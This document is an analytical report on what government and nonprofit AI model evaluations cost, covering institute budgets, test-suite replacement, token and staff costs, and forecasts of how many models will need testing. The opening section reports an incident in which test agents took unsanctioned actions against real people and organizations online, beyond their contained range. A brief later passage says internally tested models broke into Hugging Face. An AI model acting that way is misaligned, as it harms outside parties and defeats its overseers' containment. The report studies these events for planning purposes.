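Evaluators remove safeguards and ask models to attack things, so they also pay to contain the models. On 28 July 2026, the British institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test, agents had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations on the open internet.

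Within about an hour of the alert, staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. They stopped related evaluations and cut off internal access to the most capable models. Over the following days they examined all 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading, contacted the people affected, and worked with the software platform GitHub to remove what the agents had left there. The institute is auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour and planning an independent review by METR.

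AISI gives no cost for any of this. If an expert needed half a day for each of the 122 runs, reading them would take about 12 person-weeks, or $60,000 at the hypothetical rate. The audit of past evaluations could cost much more, because the institute has tested dozens of systems. An agency would also still be paying its staff while its evaluations were suspended.

Other costs will continue after the investigation. The institute is building finer controls on what its cyber ranges can reach over the network, along with monitoring that can block an agent during a run. Its earlier general security monitoring detected the activity only after it had happened. The institute is also adding checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route, because a configuration error in some runs had led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. Spending too little on task quality may therefore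 increase an evaluator's security costs later.

### How long a suite lasts

How much building the tests adds to the price of one evaluation depends on how soon they need replacing. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has written a proposal for CAISI that allots $24.6 million a year to developing evaluations and standards. In it, IFP says that finished tests "can run for many years before needing major updates". If so, an agency could hire most of its engineers at the start and later move them to other work, such as running the tests.

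Ten months after introducing its suite of 170 tasks, METR removed 15, revised 53 and added 73. Many of the changes corrected confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that were easy to cheat on. The larger suite narrowed the uncertainty for strong models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But on 8 May 2026, just over three months after releasing the new suite, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

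Replacing tasks also makes old results harder to compare with new ones. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, which means about 14,000 runs at its usual rate of roughly 1,000 per model. It couldn't retest some of the others because developers had withdrawn them. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55%, though the model had not changed.

Cyber and biology tests have also become outdated quickly. Axios reported in July 2026 that many frontier models score highly on routine cyber tests, and Cisco built its own benchmark because it had no better way to measure its new security models. Amin Karbasi, a Cisco scientist, warned that if every model scores 95%, companies may be training on the benchmark. METR says most biology benchmarks seem to last only months before models beat the experts.

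A rough calculation shows how hard it would be to build a suite that lasts. METR's newer data put the doubling time of the horizon at 131 days since 2023. If the best model starts at 16 hours and that pace continues, a suite that can still find the limits of the best model after a given time needs tasks at least as long as these:

| Intended life of the suite | Horizon at the end | One human attempt at $150 an hour |
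|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 110 hours (about 3 working weeks) | $17,000 |
| 2 years | 760 hours (about 19 working weeks) | $114,000 |
| 4 years | 36,000 hours (about 18 working years) | $5.4 million |

Evaluators will not time a person on a task that takes 18 years. The trend may slow, and they may find ways to measure strong models without human times, but a test suite like today's is unlikely to keep revealing the limits of frontier models for four years.

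The Institute for Progress's argument is stronger for other kinds of test. CAISI also checks foreign models for propaganda and backdoors, and becoming more capable doesn't necessarily make a model pass those tests. An old suite of cyber tests still works on weaker models, including many open ones. Servers and software can outlast the tasks that run on them, although METR has already replaced its own 2023 evaluation platform with Inspect, the British institute's free one.

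### Spreading the cost over models

If the suite's cost is divided equally among the models it tests, each model's share is:

**test cost per model = cost of the suite / (years it lasts × models per year)**

A hypothetical agency builds a test suite for $3 million. Known prices account for about $2.3 million of this: $710,000 for capture-the-flag tests, $770,000 for infrastructure ranges, $380,000 for human baselines and $400,000 for a biology question set. The remaining $700,000 is an assumed cost for creating software tasks and chemistry questions.

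| Life of the suite | 10 models a year | 30 models a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 years | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| 4 years | $75,000 | $25,000 |

The multi-domain evaluation in the previous section cost $220,000 in labour and inference. If an agency tests ten models a year and has to replace its suite annually, building the tests costs more than running them. If it tests 30 models a year and its suite lasts four years, building the tests adds only 11% to the $220,000 cost of each evaluation.

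The one-year and two-year rows are more realistic for agent tests of frontier models. An agency can spread out the replacement, since replacing half the suite each year costs the same on average as replacing all of it every two years. It should keep some of its test-builders permanently, because it can't count on moving them all to other work after the first suite is finished.

One $1.9 million laboratory trial a year would add $190,000 per model if the cost is spread over ten models, or about $63,000 if it is spread over 30. Each trial covers only a few models, so it would improve the evaluation of most models only indirectly, through better-tested benchmarks.

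Agencies can also share a suite. If three agencies each test ten models a year and split the cost of a two-year suite equally, each pays $50,000 per model instead of $150,000. The saving is smaller if they need different tests for their own laws or languages. Each additional organization that holds the tasks also makes a leak more likely, and a leak could end the suite's useful life early for all three.

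## What institutes spend and what planners say they need

The estimates so far add up separate costs, several of which are based on assumptions about how many people work on an evaluation and for how long. A planner can check these estimates by dividing an evaluator's annual spending by the number of models it tests in a year, though this average also includes spending on work that has little to do with testing.

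### Budgets divided by output

Britain's AI Security Institute receives £66 million a year. Its director, Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, wrote that its staff had tested more than 30 of the world's most advanced models. That took about two years, so the crude average is:

**(£66 million × 2) / 30 models = £4.4 million per model**

This is $5.9 million at about $1.34 to the pound, the rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in October 2026.

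The real cost of testing a model must be well below that, mainly because the same money pays for much else. Beaumont lists ten achievements for 2025, and testing models is one of them. In the same year the institute published a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants, ran crisis exercises for other parts of government, and maintained free testing software that other governments and companies use. It can also give out more than £15 million in grants. The estimate also uses the current funding of £66 million, while earlier budgets differed. If half of the £66 million went on testing, the average would be £2.2 million per model, and if a tenth did, it would be £440,000.

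Staff numbers narrow this down a little. The institute has more than 100 technical staff and tests about 15 models a year. The multi-domain evaluation in the comparison of labour and inference took 36 person-weeks. Fifteen evaluations of that size would take 540 person-weeks, or a year's work for about 12 people at 46 weeks each. The institute probably uses more than an eighth of its technical staff for the work it is best known for. If half of them tested models, each model would get about 150 person-weeks. The institute also studies safeguards, alignment and influence on people, which the 36 person-weeks don't cover, so that figure is probably too low for an evaluation as broad as the British institute's.

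The American centre, CAISI, looks far cheaper. IFP puts CAISI's funding for fiscal year 2026 at about $15 million, and NIST counted more than 40 completed evaluations by May 2026. At that level of funding, each evaluation cost $375,000 if the centre did all 40 in one year, or $750,000 if it took two.

Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, a profile on a website for grant-seekers, lists METR's 2025 expenses as $8.2 million and its revenue as $13.6 million, but these figures seem to come from an earlier year. The surplus of $5.4 million equals METR's entire net assets, so METR must have started the year with almost nothing. This suggests that it was METR's first year as a separate charity. METR probably spends more now. It has measured dozens of models over several years, so the table assumes 10 to 20 a year.

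| Evaluator | Yearly money | Output | Crude average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £66 million | More than 30 models in about two years | Under $5.9 million per model |
| CAISI | About $15 million | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | $375,000 (one year) to $750,000 (two years) per evaluation |
| METR | $8.2 million | 10–20 models a year (assumed) | $410,000–$820,000 per model |

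The British average is 8 to 16 times the American one, but this is little evidence about efficiency because the two countries count differently. Britain counts models, while the United States counts evaluations, so testing the same model twice can count as two. The American centre also tests foreign models that anyone can download, and a quick check of one of those may count as much as weeks of work on an unreleased model. Both countries can count their joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1, though each paid for only part of it. Outsiders are also becoming less able to check what an American evaluation involves. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the centre in November as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research.

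METR's average has the same weakness as Britain's, because the money also pays for experiments on how AI affects programmers, attacks on companies' monitoring systems and reviews of whole companies. The laboratory trial METR ran with Active Site cost $1.9 million, nearly a quarter of the $8.2 million.

### What the accounts leave out

Other omissions make evaluations look cheaper than they are. The best known is free tokens. Developers supply METR's, so its accounts leave them out. If 1,000 runs cost $10,000 to $20,000, as in the earlier estimate for one domain, 20 models a year would use $200,000 to $400,000 of tokens. That is only 2% to 5% of METR's expenses, so including it would hardly change the average cost, but it would raise the marginal cost much more. With $15,000 to $50,000 of labour per measurement, the missing tokens could be from a sixth to more than half of the full cost.

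Grants for computing are easier to trace because funders sometimes list them separately. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $600,000 grant for computing from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, in July 2026. That would buy 60,000 agent runs at $10 each. But Epoch AI does much besides running benchmarks, and it can also use general donations for computing, including $22.7 million from the same funder in October. The $600,000 therefore indicates how much a research group of this kind may need for computing beyond its general funds, but not how much it spends on evaluations.

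The British institute has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, which the £66 million presumably doesn't include. These facilities are valuable for research and for testing models with downloadable weights, which the institute can run itself. They don't help with testing the most capable closed models, which run on the developer's servers, so somebody has to pay for the tokens or donate them.

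A new British laboratory shows how much developers can contribute. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, with up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The laboratory will work on detecting biological threats rather than testing models. If the companies provide the full amount, public money will make up a third of its resources. The credits probably cost the companies less than £200 million, since token prices normally include a profit margin, but a public body that lost them would have to pay the market price to replace them.

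Staff on loan are another hidden cost. IFP suggests that CAISI could borrow people from other agencies through "non-reimbursable details", in which the home agency keeps paying the salary. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 a year per employee, five such people would be worth $1.75 million, or 12% of the centre's current funding. In the o1 evaluation, specialists from two other American agencies read transcripts, and their time would not normally appear in the centre's accounts either. IFP also expects other departments to help build the tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. A country without such departments, or whose departments won't lend their experts, would have to pay for this work itself.

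Classified work can distort the average cost in either direction. It needs staff with security clearances and secure rooms and computers, and if another agency pays for some of these, the average is too low. If the institute spends its own money on secret evaluations but leaves them out of its public count, the average is too high.

### Budget changes in late 2026

HM Treasury also announced an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute on 24 October 2026, for testing, research and technical standards. It didn't say how many years the money covers. If the £66 million a year continues, the new money would raise the institute's annual budget to £106 million if spread over three years, or £90 million if spread over five. At 15 models a year, the crude average per model would rise from £4.4 million to £7.1 million or £6 million, even if no evaluation became more expensive.

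The Budget four days later also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit (Koopman, 2026, *Budget 2026*). The unit will respond to incidents and detect AI systems that operate outside their intended controls. This money is separate from the £120 million and does not belong in an estimate of what Britain pays to test models.

American funding is less certain. The $15 million for 2026 is $10 million from Congress plus half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund. IFP says the loan covered only the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years. The 2027 fiscal year began in October without a full budget. According to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, the stopgap law that funds the government expires on 11 December, and Congress is still negotiating. Stopgap laws usually continue the previous year's appropriations.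 If this one does that for CAISI and nothing has replaced the loan, the centre now has about $10 million a year, a third less than in fiscal 2026.

NIST could easily cover the missing $5 million. IFP says the account for NIST's laboratories holds about $1.1 billion, and that NIST's leadership can move roughly 70% of it between projects. The shortfall is less than 1% of the money they can move.

Every funding figure proposed for the centre is higher than its current budget. The President's budget request for 2027 is $27 million, with an $11 million base and $16 million for rapid testing of frontier systems, evaluations of Chinese models and studies of AI progress. In June, a House committee advanced a bill by the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte to write the centre into law and authorize its funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported.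 Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. Obernolte has said the centre probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The director of the White House science office told lawmakers only that it would benefit from more resources.

### Inside the Institute for Progress budget

IFP's proposal, the most detailed public plan, has two versions. A "limited" centre would cost $26 million a year and run basic evaluations of critical risks in new American and foreign models. An "equipped" centre would cost $84 million a year and carry out all its tasks under the government's AI Action Plan. The higher figure is close to Britain's £66 million (about $88 million), but this only weakly confirms the estimate, because IFP compared its estimates with the British institute's staffing when it made them.

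The budget depends on the cost of an employee. IFP starts from a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplies it by 1.8 to get about $350,000. The multiplier comes from NIST's accounts, in which internal operations cost 1.78 times as much as salaries. IFP uses the $350,000 figure for every employee, though it acknowledges that this is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers, whom the centre would have to pay above the ordinary scale to compete with industry.

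With 46 working weeks a year, $350,000 comes to about $7,600 per person-week. Salary accounts for about $4,200 of that, so the hypothetical $5,000 used earlier covers little beyond pay. At $7,600, the 36 person-weeks of a multi-domain evaluation cost $274,000 instead of $180,000. Adding $40,000 for inference brings the total to about $314,000, compared with the earlier $220,000. The full rate applies to an agency that has to hire, but one that already has offices and administrators may spend less on an additional evaluation, because part of the multiplier covers those.

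IFP gives the cost of four areas of work in the equipped version. Dividing each by $350,000 gives the number of employees.

| Area of work | Yearly cost | Implied staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |

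These add up to $52 million. The other $32 million pays for support staff, overhead, outside contracts and computing. IFP adds 10% to personnel costs for overhead, then budgets 10% of the result for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. If *P* is the cost of all personnel, the total is:

**total = *P* × 1.10 × (1 + 0.10 + 0.08) = 1.298 × *P***

Working backwards from the two totals gives the following budgets.

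| | Limited centre | Equipped centre |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel | $20.0 million | $64.7 million |
| Staff at $350,000 each | 57 | 185 |
| Other overhead | $2.0 million | $6.5 million |
| Contracts and grants | $2.2 million | $7.1 million |
| Computing | $1.8 million | $5.7 million |
| **Total** | **$26.0 million** | **$84.0 million** |

The published numbers are not fully consistent. In the equipped version, the personnel total is $12.7 million higher than the sum of the four areas of work. That difference would pay for about 36 support staff, or one for every four other employees, but IFP says it assumed one for every six to ten. With that ratio the total would be $74 million to $79 million, which may be why IFP writes "up to" $84 million. The overhead may also be partly double-counted, because the 1.8 multiplier already covers most of what NIST spends on top of salaries. An equipped centre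 might therefore cost several million dollars less than IFP's total, unless it had to pay much more for senior researchers.

The $13.7 million is the part most relevant to the price of an evaluation, but it covers more than testing. The 39 people it funds would also study how other countries adopt AI, work with the intelligence agencies and help set up a centre where companies share reports of AI-enabled attacks. The figure excludes their share of support staff, overhead, contracts and computing. If those costs are allocated in proportion to personnel, the full price of this area is about $22 million. A planner who divides $13.7 million by a number of models would leave out more than a third of that total and include the cost of staff who never test a model.

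IFP gives the development of tests and standards almost twice as much as monitoring and testing. The hypothetical agency with the $3 million test suite would spend more on testing than on development. Replacing the suite every two years would cost $1.5 million a year, and testing ten models would cost about $3.1 million at the higher labour rate. The proportions differ partly because IFP's larger sum also covers standards, such as how to build secure government data centres, and research on hidden backdoors in models, which IFP calls an open problem that could absorb many more staff.

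### Whether 8% is enough for computing

At today's prices, the equipped centre's $5.7 million is generous. Forty multi-domain evaluations a year, at $40,000 of inference each, would cost $1.6 million, leaving $4.1 million for developing tests, rerunning older models for comparison and doing research. The limited centre would have only $1.8 million, so the same 40 evaluations would use almost all of it. It would have to do fewer or get tokens from developers.

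The money might not last long, though, because the cost of a frontier run could grow between 3.5-fold and 17-fold a year. After one year, the $1.6 million would become $5.6 million at the slower rate, nearly the equipped centre's entire computing budget. At the faster rate it would become $27 million, almost five times that budget and more than the total cost of the limited centre. Question sets for biology and chemistry may grow more slowly, and ending tests early would save money. But at the faster rate, the bill would exceed the budget even if such savings cut it by three quarters.

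A fixed percentage is a poor way to budget for computing because it ties the amount to the size of the staff. A centre's computing bill could triple without any new hires because the latest models can work for longer. An agency would do better to budget for computing per evaluation and revise the amount every few months. If developers provided the tokens, 8% could be enough for several years, but the agency would then depend on the companies it tests.

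### What evaluation contracts cost

The contract budget may run short before the computing budget does. The two laboratory trials a year that METR proposes would use more than half of the equipped centre's $7.1 million, and a single trial would use most of the limited centre's $2.2 million. The British contracts for cyber tests, worth about $3.3 million, would have exceeded the limited centre's annual contract budget.

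Most known contracts pay for programmes of work rather than for testing a set number of models, so dividing the European AI Office's €9.08 million tender or Britain's £5 million for outside research and evaluations by a number of models would be a mistake, as it is with an institute's whole budget.

Epoch AI's list of clients includes model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025 and technical consultations for the European AI Office in 2026. Epoch AI doesn't publish the value of each contract, but it says it may leave out work worth less than $30,000 and tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants. An evaluation on the list therefore probably cost $30,000 or more. This is compatible with the earlier estimate for one domain with agent tasks, which comes to between $33,000 and $96,000 at $7,600 per person-week.

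IFP suggests that other federal agencies could buy evaluations from CAISI under the Economy Act, which lets one agency pay another for services. This could produce an official American price, because the Act bases payment on actual cost. CAISI would have to work out what it spends on each evaluation it sells, including a share of its staff and computing.

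## How many models a year a given budget could cover

Until a public body sells evaluations at a published price, a planner has to estimate how many models a budget will cover. The estimate is a single division:

**models per year = (yearly budget × share spent on running evaluations) / marginal cost per model**

The number of models a budget could cover in a year is an upper limit. An agency will test fewer if it has too few evaluators or if several models arrive at once.

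### A worked case

The example uses the smaller of the two budgets that IFP proposed for the American centre, CAISI.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $26 million | Sourced: IFP's "limited" centre |
| Share spent on running evaluations | 50% | Assumed |
| Cost of a person-week | $7,600 | IFP's $350,000 per employee over an assumed 46 weeks |
| Staff time per model | 80 person-weeks | Assumed |
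| Risk domains | 4 | Assumed |
| Inference per domain | $85,000 | Assumed |

Staff time costs $608,000 per model and inference $340,000, for a marginal cost of $948,000. Half of the $26 million budget pays for 13 evaluations, with a little left over. The other half pays for building tests, research, standards and management. Dividing the whole budget by 13 gives an average cost of $2 million per model.

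Both large assumptions are well above the earlier four-domain estimate of 36 person-weeks and $40,000 of inference. The extra staff time allows for expert red-teaming and attacks on safeguards. The $85,000 is the price of 1,000 cyber range runs at $85 each, far more than any domain needs today. But if frontier runs rise in price at the rates projected earlier, a $40,000 inference bill will reach $340,000 in nine to 21 months, and agencies often set budgets a year ahead.

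The next table uses the worked case as the middle price of a multi-domain evaluation and adds a low and a high price. All the staff times are assumptions.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark pass: staff time | 1 person-week | 2 person-weeks | 3 person-weeks |
| Benchmark pass: inference | $1,100 | $5,000 | $40,000 |
| **Benchmark pass: price** | **$8,700** | **$20,200** | **$62,800** |
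| Multi-domain: staff time | 36 person-weeks | 80 person-weeks | 150 person-weeks |
| Multi-domain: inference | $40,000 | $340,000 | $680,000 |
| **Multi-domain: price** | **$314,000** | **$948,000** | **$1,820,000** |

The three inference prices for a benchmark pass are the costs of running GPT-5 once, Claude Opus 4.1 once, and Claude Opus 4.1 eight times on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. In the high multi-domain case, the evaluator runs everything twice and spends 150 person-weeks on each model, which is the time each model would get if half of the British institute's technical staff tested models.

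ABC News puts the American centre's current budget at $10 million a year. If an agency spent half its budget on evaluations, it could cover the following numbers of models a year with that amount or with either of IFP's two budgets.

| Yearly budget | Benchmark passes, middle price | Multi-domain, high price | Multi-domain, middle price | Multi-domain, low price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 247 | 2 | 5 | 15 |
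| $26 million | 643 | 7 | 13 | 41 |
| $84 million | 2,079 | 23 | 44 | 133 |

The records of the two government institutes provide a rough check on these numbers. CAISI completed more than 40 evaluations on a budget of about $15 million a year. If it took two years and spent half of its money on them, each cost at most $375,000 on average, which is close to the low price. Most of those evaluations must therefore have been much smaller than the worked case. Britain's institute has the equivalent of about $88 million a year and tests about 15 models. At $948,000 each, testing them would use 16% of its budget. If it spends half its budget on testing, each model costs about $2.9 million on average.

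The 50% share may be too high for any agency that also does research and writes standards. IFP's plan for an $84 million centre would spend about $22 million, or about a quarter, on monitoring and evaluation, including overhead and computing. That would pay for 23 evaluations at the middle price instead of 44.

### Which inputs matter most

Each row below changes one input in the $26 million case, which covers 13 models, and leaves the others as they were.

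| Input | Cheaper value | Models | More expensive value | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Benchmark pass, middle price | 643 | Multi-domain, high price | 7 |
| Token budget per run | One fifth | 19 | Five times | 5 |
| Share spent on running evaluations | 75% | 20 | 25% | 6 |
| Staff time | 40 person-weeks | 20 | 160 person-weeks | 8 |
| Repeats per task | Half | 16 | Double | 10 |
| Source of tokens | Developer donates them | 21 | Agency pays (worked case) | 13 |
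| Life of the tests | Four years | 14 | One year | 12 |

Depth matters far more than anything else. One multi-domain evaluation costs as much as 47 benchmark passes.

Once an agency has settled on a multi-domain evaluation, the token limit affects the number of models it can cover more than any other factor. The token-limit row assumes that cost rises in proportion to the limit, which overstates the effect somewhat because many runs finish before they reach it. Longer tasks could raise costs in the same way. If the $340,000 inference bill grew 3.5-fold in a year, the slower projected rate, the agency could afford to evaluate seven models, but only two at the faster rate of 17-fold.

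Free tokens would protect the budget from that growth. In the worked case, they let it cover eight more models. After a year of growth, they would let it cover 14 to 19 more.

How long the test suite lasts matters least here because a $3 million suite is small compared with a $26 million budget. The calculation assumes that the agency normally replaces the suite every two years. Faster replacement would leave less money for evaluations, and slower replacement would leave more. The effect would be larger for an agency with $10 million, which could test six models a year if the suite lasted four years but only three if it had to rebuild the suite every year.

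METR's recent experience supports the shorter lifetimes. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues were publishing results from tasks far longer than those in the original suite. They also asked models to design new evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An agency therefore shouldn't yet count on AI to rebuild its tests cheaply.

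The table doesn't account for an old suite becoming less reliable as models solve more of its tasks. The few unsolved tasks carry more weight, and the result depends increasingly on how analysts fit the curve. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones.

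### When money is not the limit

An agency can have enough money in total but spend too little of it on evaluation staff. IFP's equipped centre would employ 39 people for monitoring and evaluation. Even if they did nothing but test models, they could complete only 22 evaluations a year at 80 person-weeks each. The limited centre would have about 12 people in these roles if it divided its staff in the same proportions.

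| Limit on evaluations at the middle price | Limited centre ($26 million) | Equipped centre ($84 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the total budget | 13 | 44 |
| Evaluation staff | 6 | 22 |
| Computing budget | 5 | 16 |

The lowest number in each column is the most evaluations that centre could run in a year. The 8% that IFP sets aside for computing would cover five evaluations at the limited centre and 16 at the equipped one. Even with free tokens, the centres could run only six and 22, because they would not have enough staff for more. To reach 13 or 44, a centre would have to move money from its other work into both tokens and evaluators.

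Hiring takes time, and a small team can lose people quickly. ABC News reports that people have left CAISI, that the government hired and fired one director within days in April 2026, and that the next director resigned after a few months.

Time can be an even tighter limit. A US executive order from June 2026, EO 14409, asks developers to give the government certain models for up to 30 days before their first release to selected partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Finishing 80 person-weeks of work in 30 days takes a team of 19 people. If 13 models a year were evenly spaced, one would arrive every 28 days, and a single team could almost keep up.

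Models don't arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random and none can wait, queueing theory gives the share that an agency with *k* teams has to turn away:

**share missed = (*a*^*k* / *k*!) / (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*^*k* / *k*!)**

Here *a* is the average number of models in their 30-day window at any time, which is 13 × 30/365, or 1.07. One team would miss 52% of the models, two teams 22% and three teams 7%. Three teams would total 57 people, as many as IFP's limited centre would employ for all its work. The formula may underestimate the share missed, because rival companies sometimes release models close together. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compares Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which both came out in November 2026.

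An agency that must finish every evaluation before the model is released needs enough evaluators for its busiest month. It would need far fewer if it could finish some evaluations after release. Evaluators can use the time between releases to build tests or examine models that are already public.

### How many models there are to test

Forecasters usually count models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train them. Compute is easier to measure than danger, and the European Union's AI Act uses it to help identify general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", on which it places extra duties. The category includes models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

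*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will pass such thresholds. Kumar and Manning projected the world's AI computing power, which grows about fourfold a year in their median case. They assigned 30% to 40% of it to training models for release, then divided that share among models of different sizes as developers had done from 2017 to 2023. In those years, models ten times as large received about ten times as much compute in total. They ran this calculation 1,000 times to get a median and a 90% interval for each year.

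The median forecast is 77 models above 10^25 FLOP (interval 51 to 119) and 24 above 10^26 by the end of 2026, rising to 165 and 81 by the end of 2028. These counts are cumulative, so an agency that tests each model once needs the number of new models each year, which the table gives. For the fixed thresholds, that number is the difference between consecutive years' medians.

| New models, median forecast | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
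|---|---|---|---|
| At least a third of the largest model's compute | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| At least a tenth of the largest model's compute | 15 | 16 | 15 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 17 | 23 | 34 |
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 32 | 40 | 48 |

A fixed threshold brings in more models every year, while one that moves with the largest model keeps the workload nearly constant, which suits an agency with a fixed budget. But a moving threshold also drops models that were at the frontier a year or two earlier, even though any that could help an attacker then still can.

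The 90% interval for 2026 is 6 to 29 models with at least a tenth of the largest model's compute. When Kumar and Manning applied their method to past years, the true number always fell within the interval, but it was above the median in three of the four years. In 2021, there were 19 such models, while the median estimate was nine. On the other hand, the forecasts count models from anywhere in the world, including some that developers never offer in Europe or the United States.

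Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached a similar result with a different method, starting from investment in the largest training run. It projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 to 80 across scenarios) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The two forecasts aren't fully independent, since both use Epoch AI's database of notable models.

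Epoch AI's list, which ends in mid-2025, names 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and mentions 22 more that might have been. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so Epoch AI estimated some figures from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI checked this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An agency without a legal right to the true figures would not always know which models were in scope. The list also includes the video generators Sora and Veo, which evaluators would not test for hacking ability.

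Published work by METR and Epoch AI names at least 14 new models in 2026 from four leading developers.

| Developer | New models in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 |

This count is a minimum because it leaves out smaller versions, Chinese models and any model that METR and Epoch AI didn't mention. It is still close to the median forecast of 15 models near the frontier, but this is partly a coincidence. Several of the counted models are probably updates that share a training run, and Epoch AI would count those only once.

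### What counts as one model

The number of models to test can double or halve depending on how an agency counts versions of the same system. Epoch AI counts distinct training runs. It treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. But they are quite different systems for an evaluator, because the further training turned V3 into a reasoning model.

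The European rules may take an approach similar to Epoch AI's. According to Epoch AI, discussions in 2025 suggested that regulators would treat a modified model as new only if the change significantly altered its risk. Checking whether it did takes at least a benchmark pass. Kumar and Manning's forecast doesn't count versions made by companies that modify other developers' models, though they note that these companies could also come under the Act.

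One release can also include several versions that need testing, such as the two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol that METR (2026) received. A second version costs less than the first because the evaluator has already set up the tests. If it needs the full $340,000 of inference again but, we assume, only ten more person-weeks of work, it adds $416,000. An agency with $13 million that tested two versions of every model could cover nine models instead of 13.

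Testing every checkpoint, or saved stage of training, would cost too much. Hugging Face gives the example of Pythia, a family of 16 small research models with 154 public checkpoints each. A benchmark pass on every checkpoint of one such model would cost $3.1 million at the middle price, so an agency would have to choose a few checkpoints, such as the last one before release.

Counts of releases leave out models that a company uses only internally, and laws differ in how they treat these models. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research and development that a company has not yet put on the market. The Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) discussed this gap in *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), because the OpenAI models that broke into the platform Hugging Face in summer 2026 were still in internal testing. The American order goes further, and IAPP, an association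 of privacy professionals, quotes its provision that developers and the government should assess models "under development".

An agency could set the depth of each evaluation by how much is new in the model. In a hypothetical year, it might give seven new models the full evaluation at $948,000 each, eight updates a shorter one at $416,000 each, and 20 smaller versions a benchmark pass at $20,200 each. Covering these 35 versions would cost $10.4 million, which fits within the $13 million. The shorter evaluation is the weak point, because an update can bring a large jump in ability, as R1 did.

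### Supply against demand

At the middle price, and with half of each budget going to evaluations, supply and demand in 2026 compare as follows.

| Yearly budget | Models covered | Share of the 15 near the frontier | Share of the 32 new ones above 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 5 | 33% | 16% |
| $26 million | 13 | 87% | 41% |
| $84 million | 44 | 100% | 100% |

A $26 million agency could therefore test nearly all of the 15 models near the frontier in a typical year, but only if it moved enough money into staff and tokens. With IFP's staffing, the limited centre's six evaluations would cover 40% of them. The equipped centre's 22 evaluations would cover all 15, but only about two thirds of the new models above the European threshold. By 2028, even 44 evaluations would not cover all 48 new models above that threshold.

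Testing every model already on the market would cost much more. Testing the 77 models above 10^25 FLOP forecast for the end of 2026 would cost $73 million at the middle price. An agency might also want to retest some of them when better scaffolds appear.

METR's record is direct evidence of a shortfall in evaluations. Its time horizons page lists about 18 models measured in the year to 8 May 2026, but METR had measured only five of the eight leading 2026 models named there. Each measurement covers a single domain and takes perhaps 3 to 10 person-weeks, so an evaluator covering four domains with the same staff would have missed more.

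Developers supply METR's tokens, so a shortage of money for inference can't explain the gap. Staff time probably explains part of it, but the missing models may also include some that were too capable for METR's tests. More evaluators would not have solved that problem without new tasks.

### Triage

When choosing which models to test, METR gives priority to evaluations that help someone assess the risks of autonomous AI, though it sometimes measures a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity. A public agency that can't test every model would need a rule for choosing models that it could defend to the companies it tests and to those it passes over.

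Screening all 32 new models above 10^25 FLOP first, with one benchmark pass each, would cost about $650,000, less than one multi-domain evaluation. An agency with a $26 million budget could do this and still afford 13 full evaluations. An agency with $10 million could afford four full evaluations instead of five.

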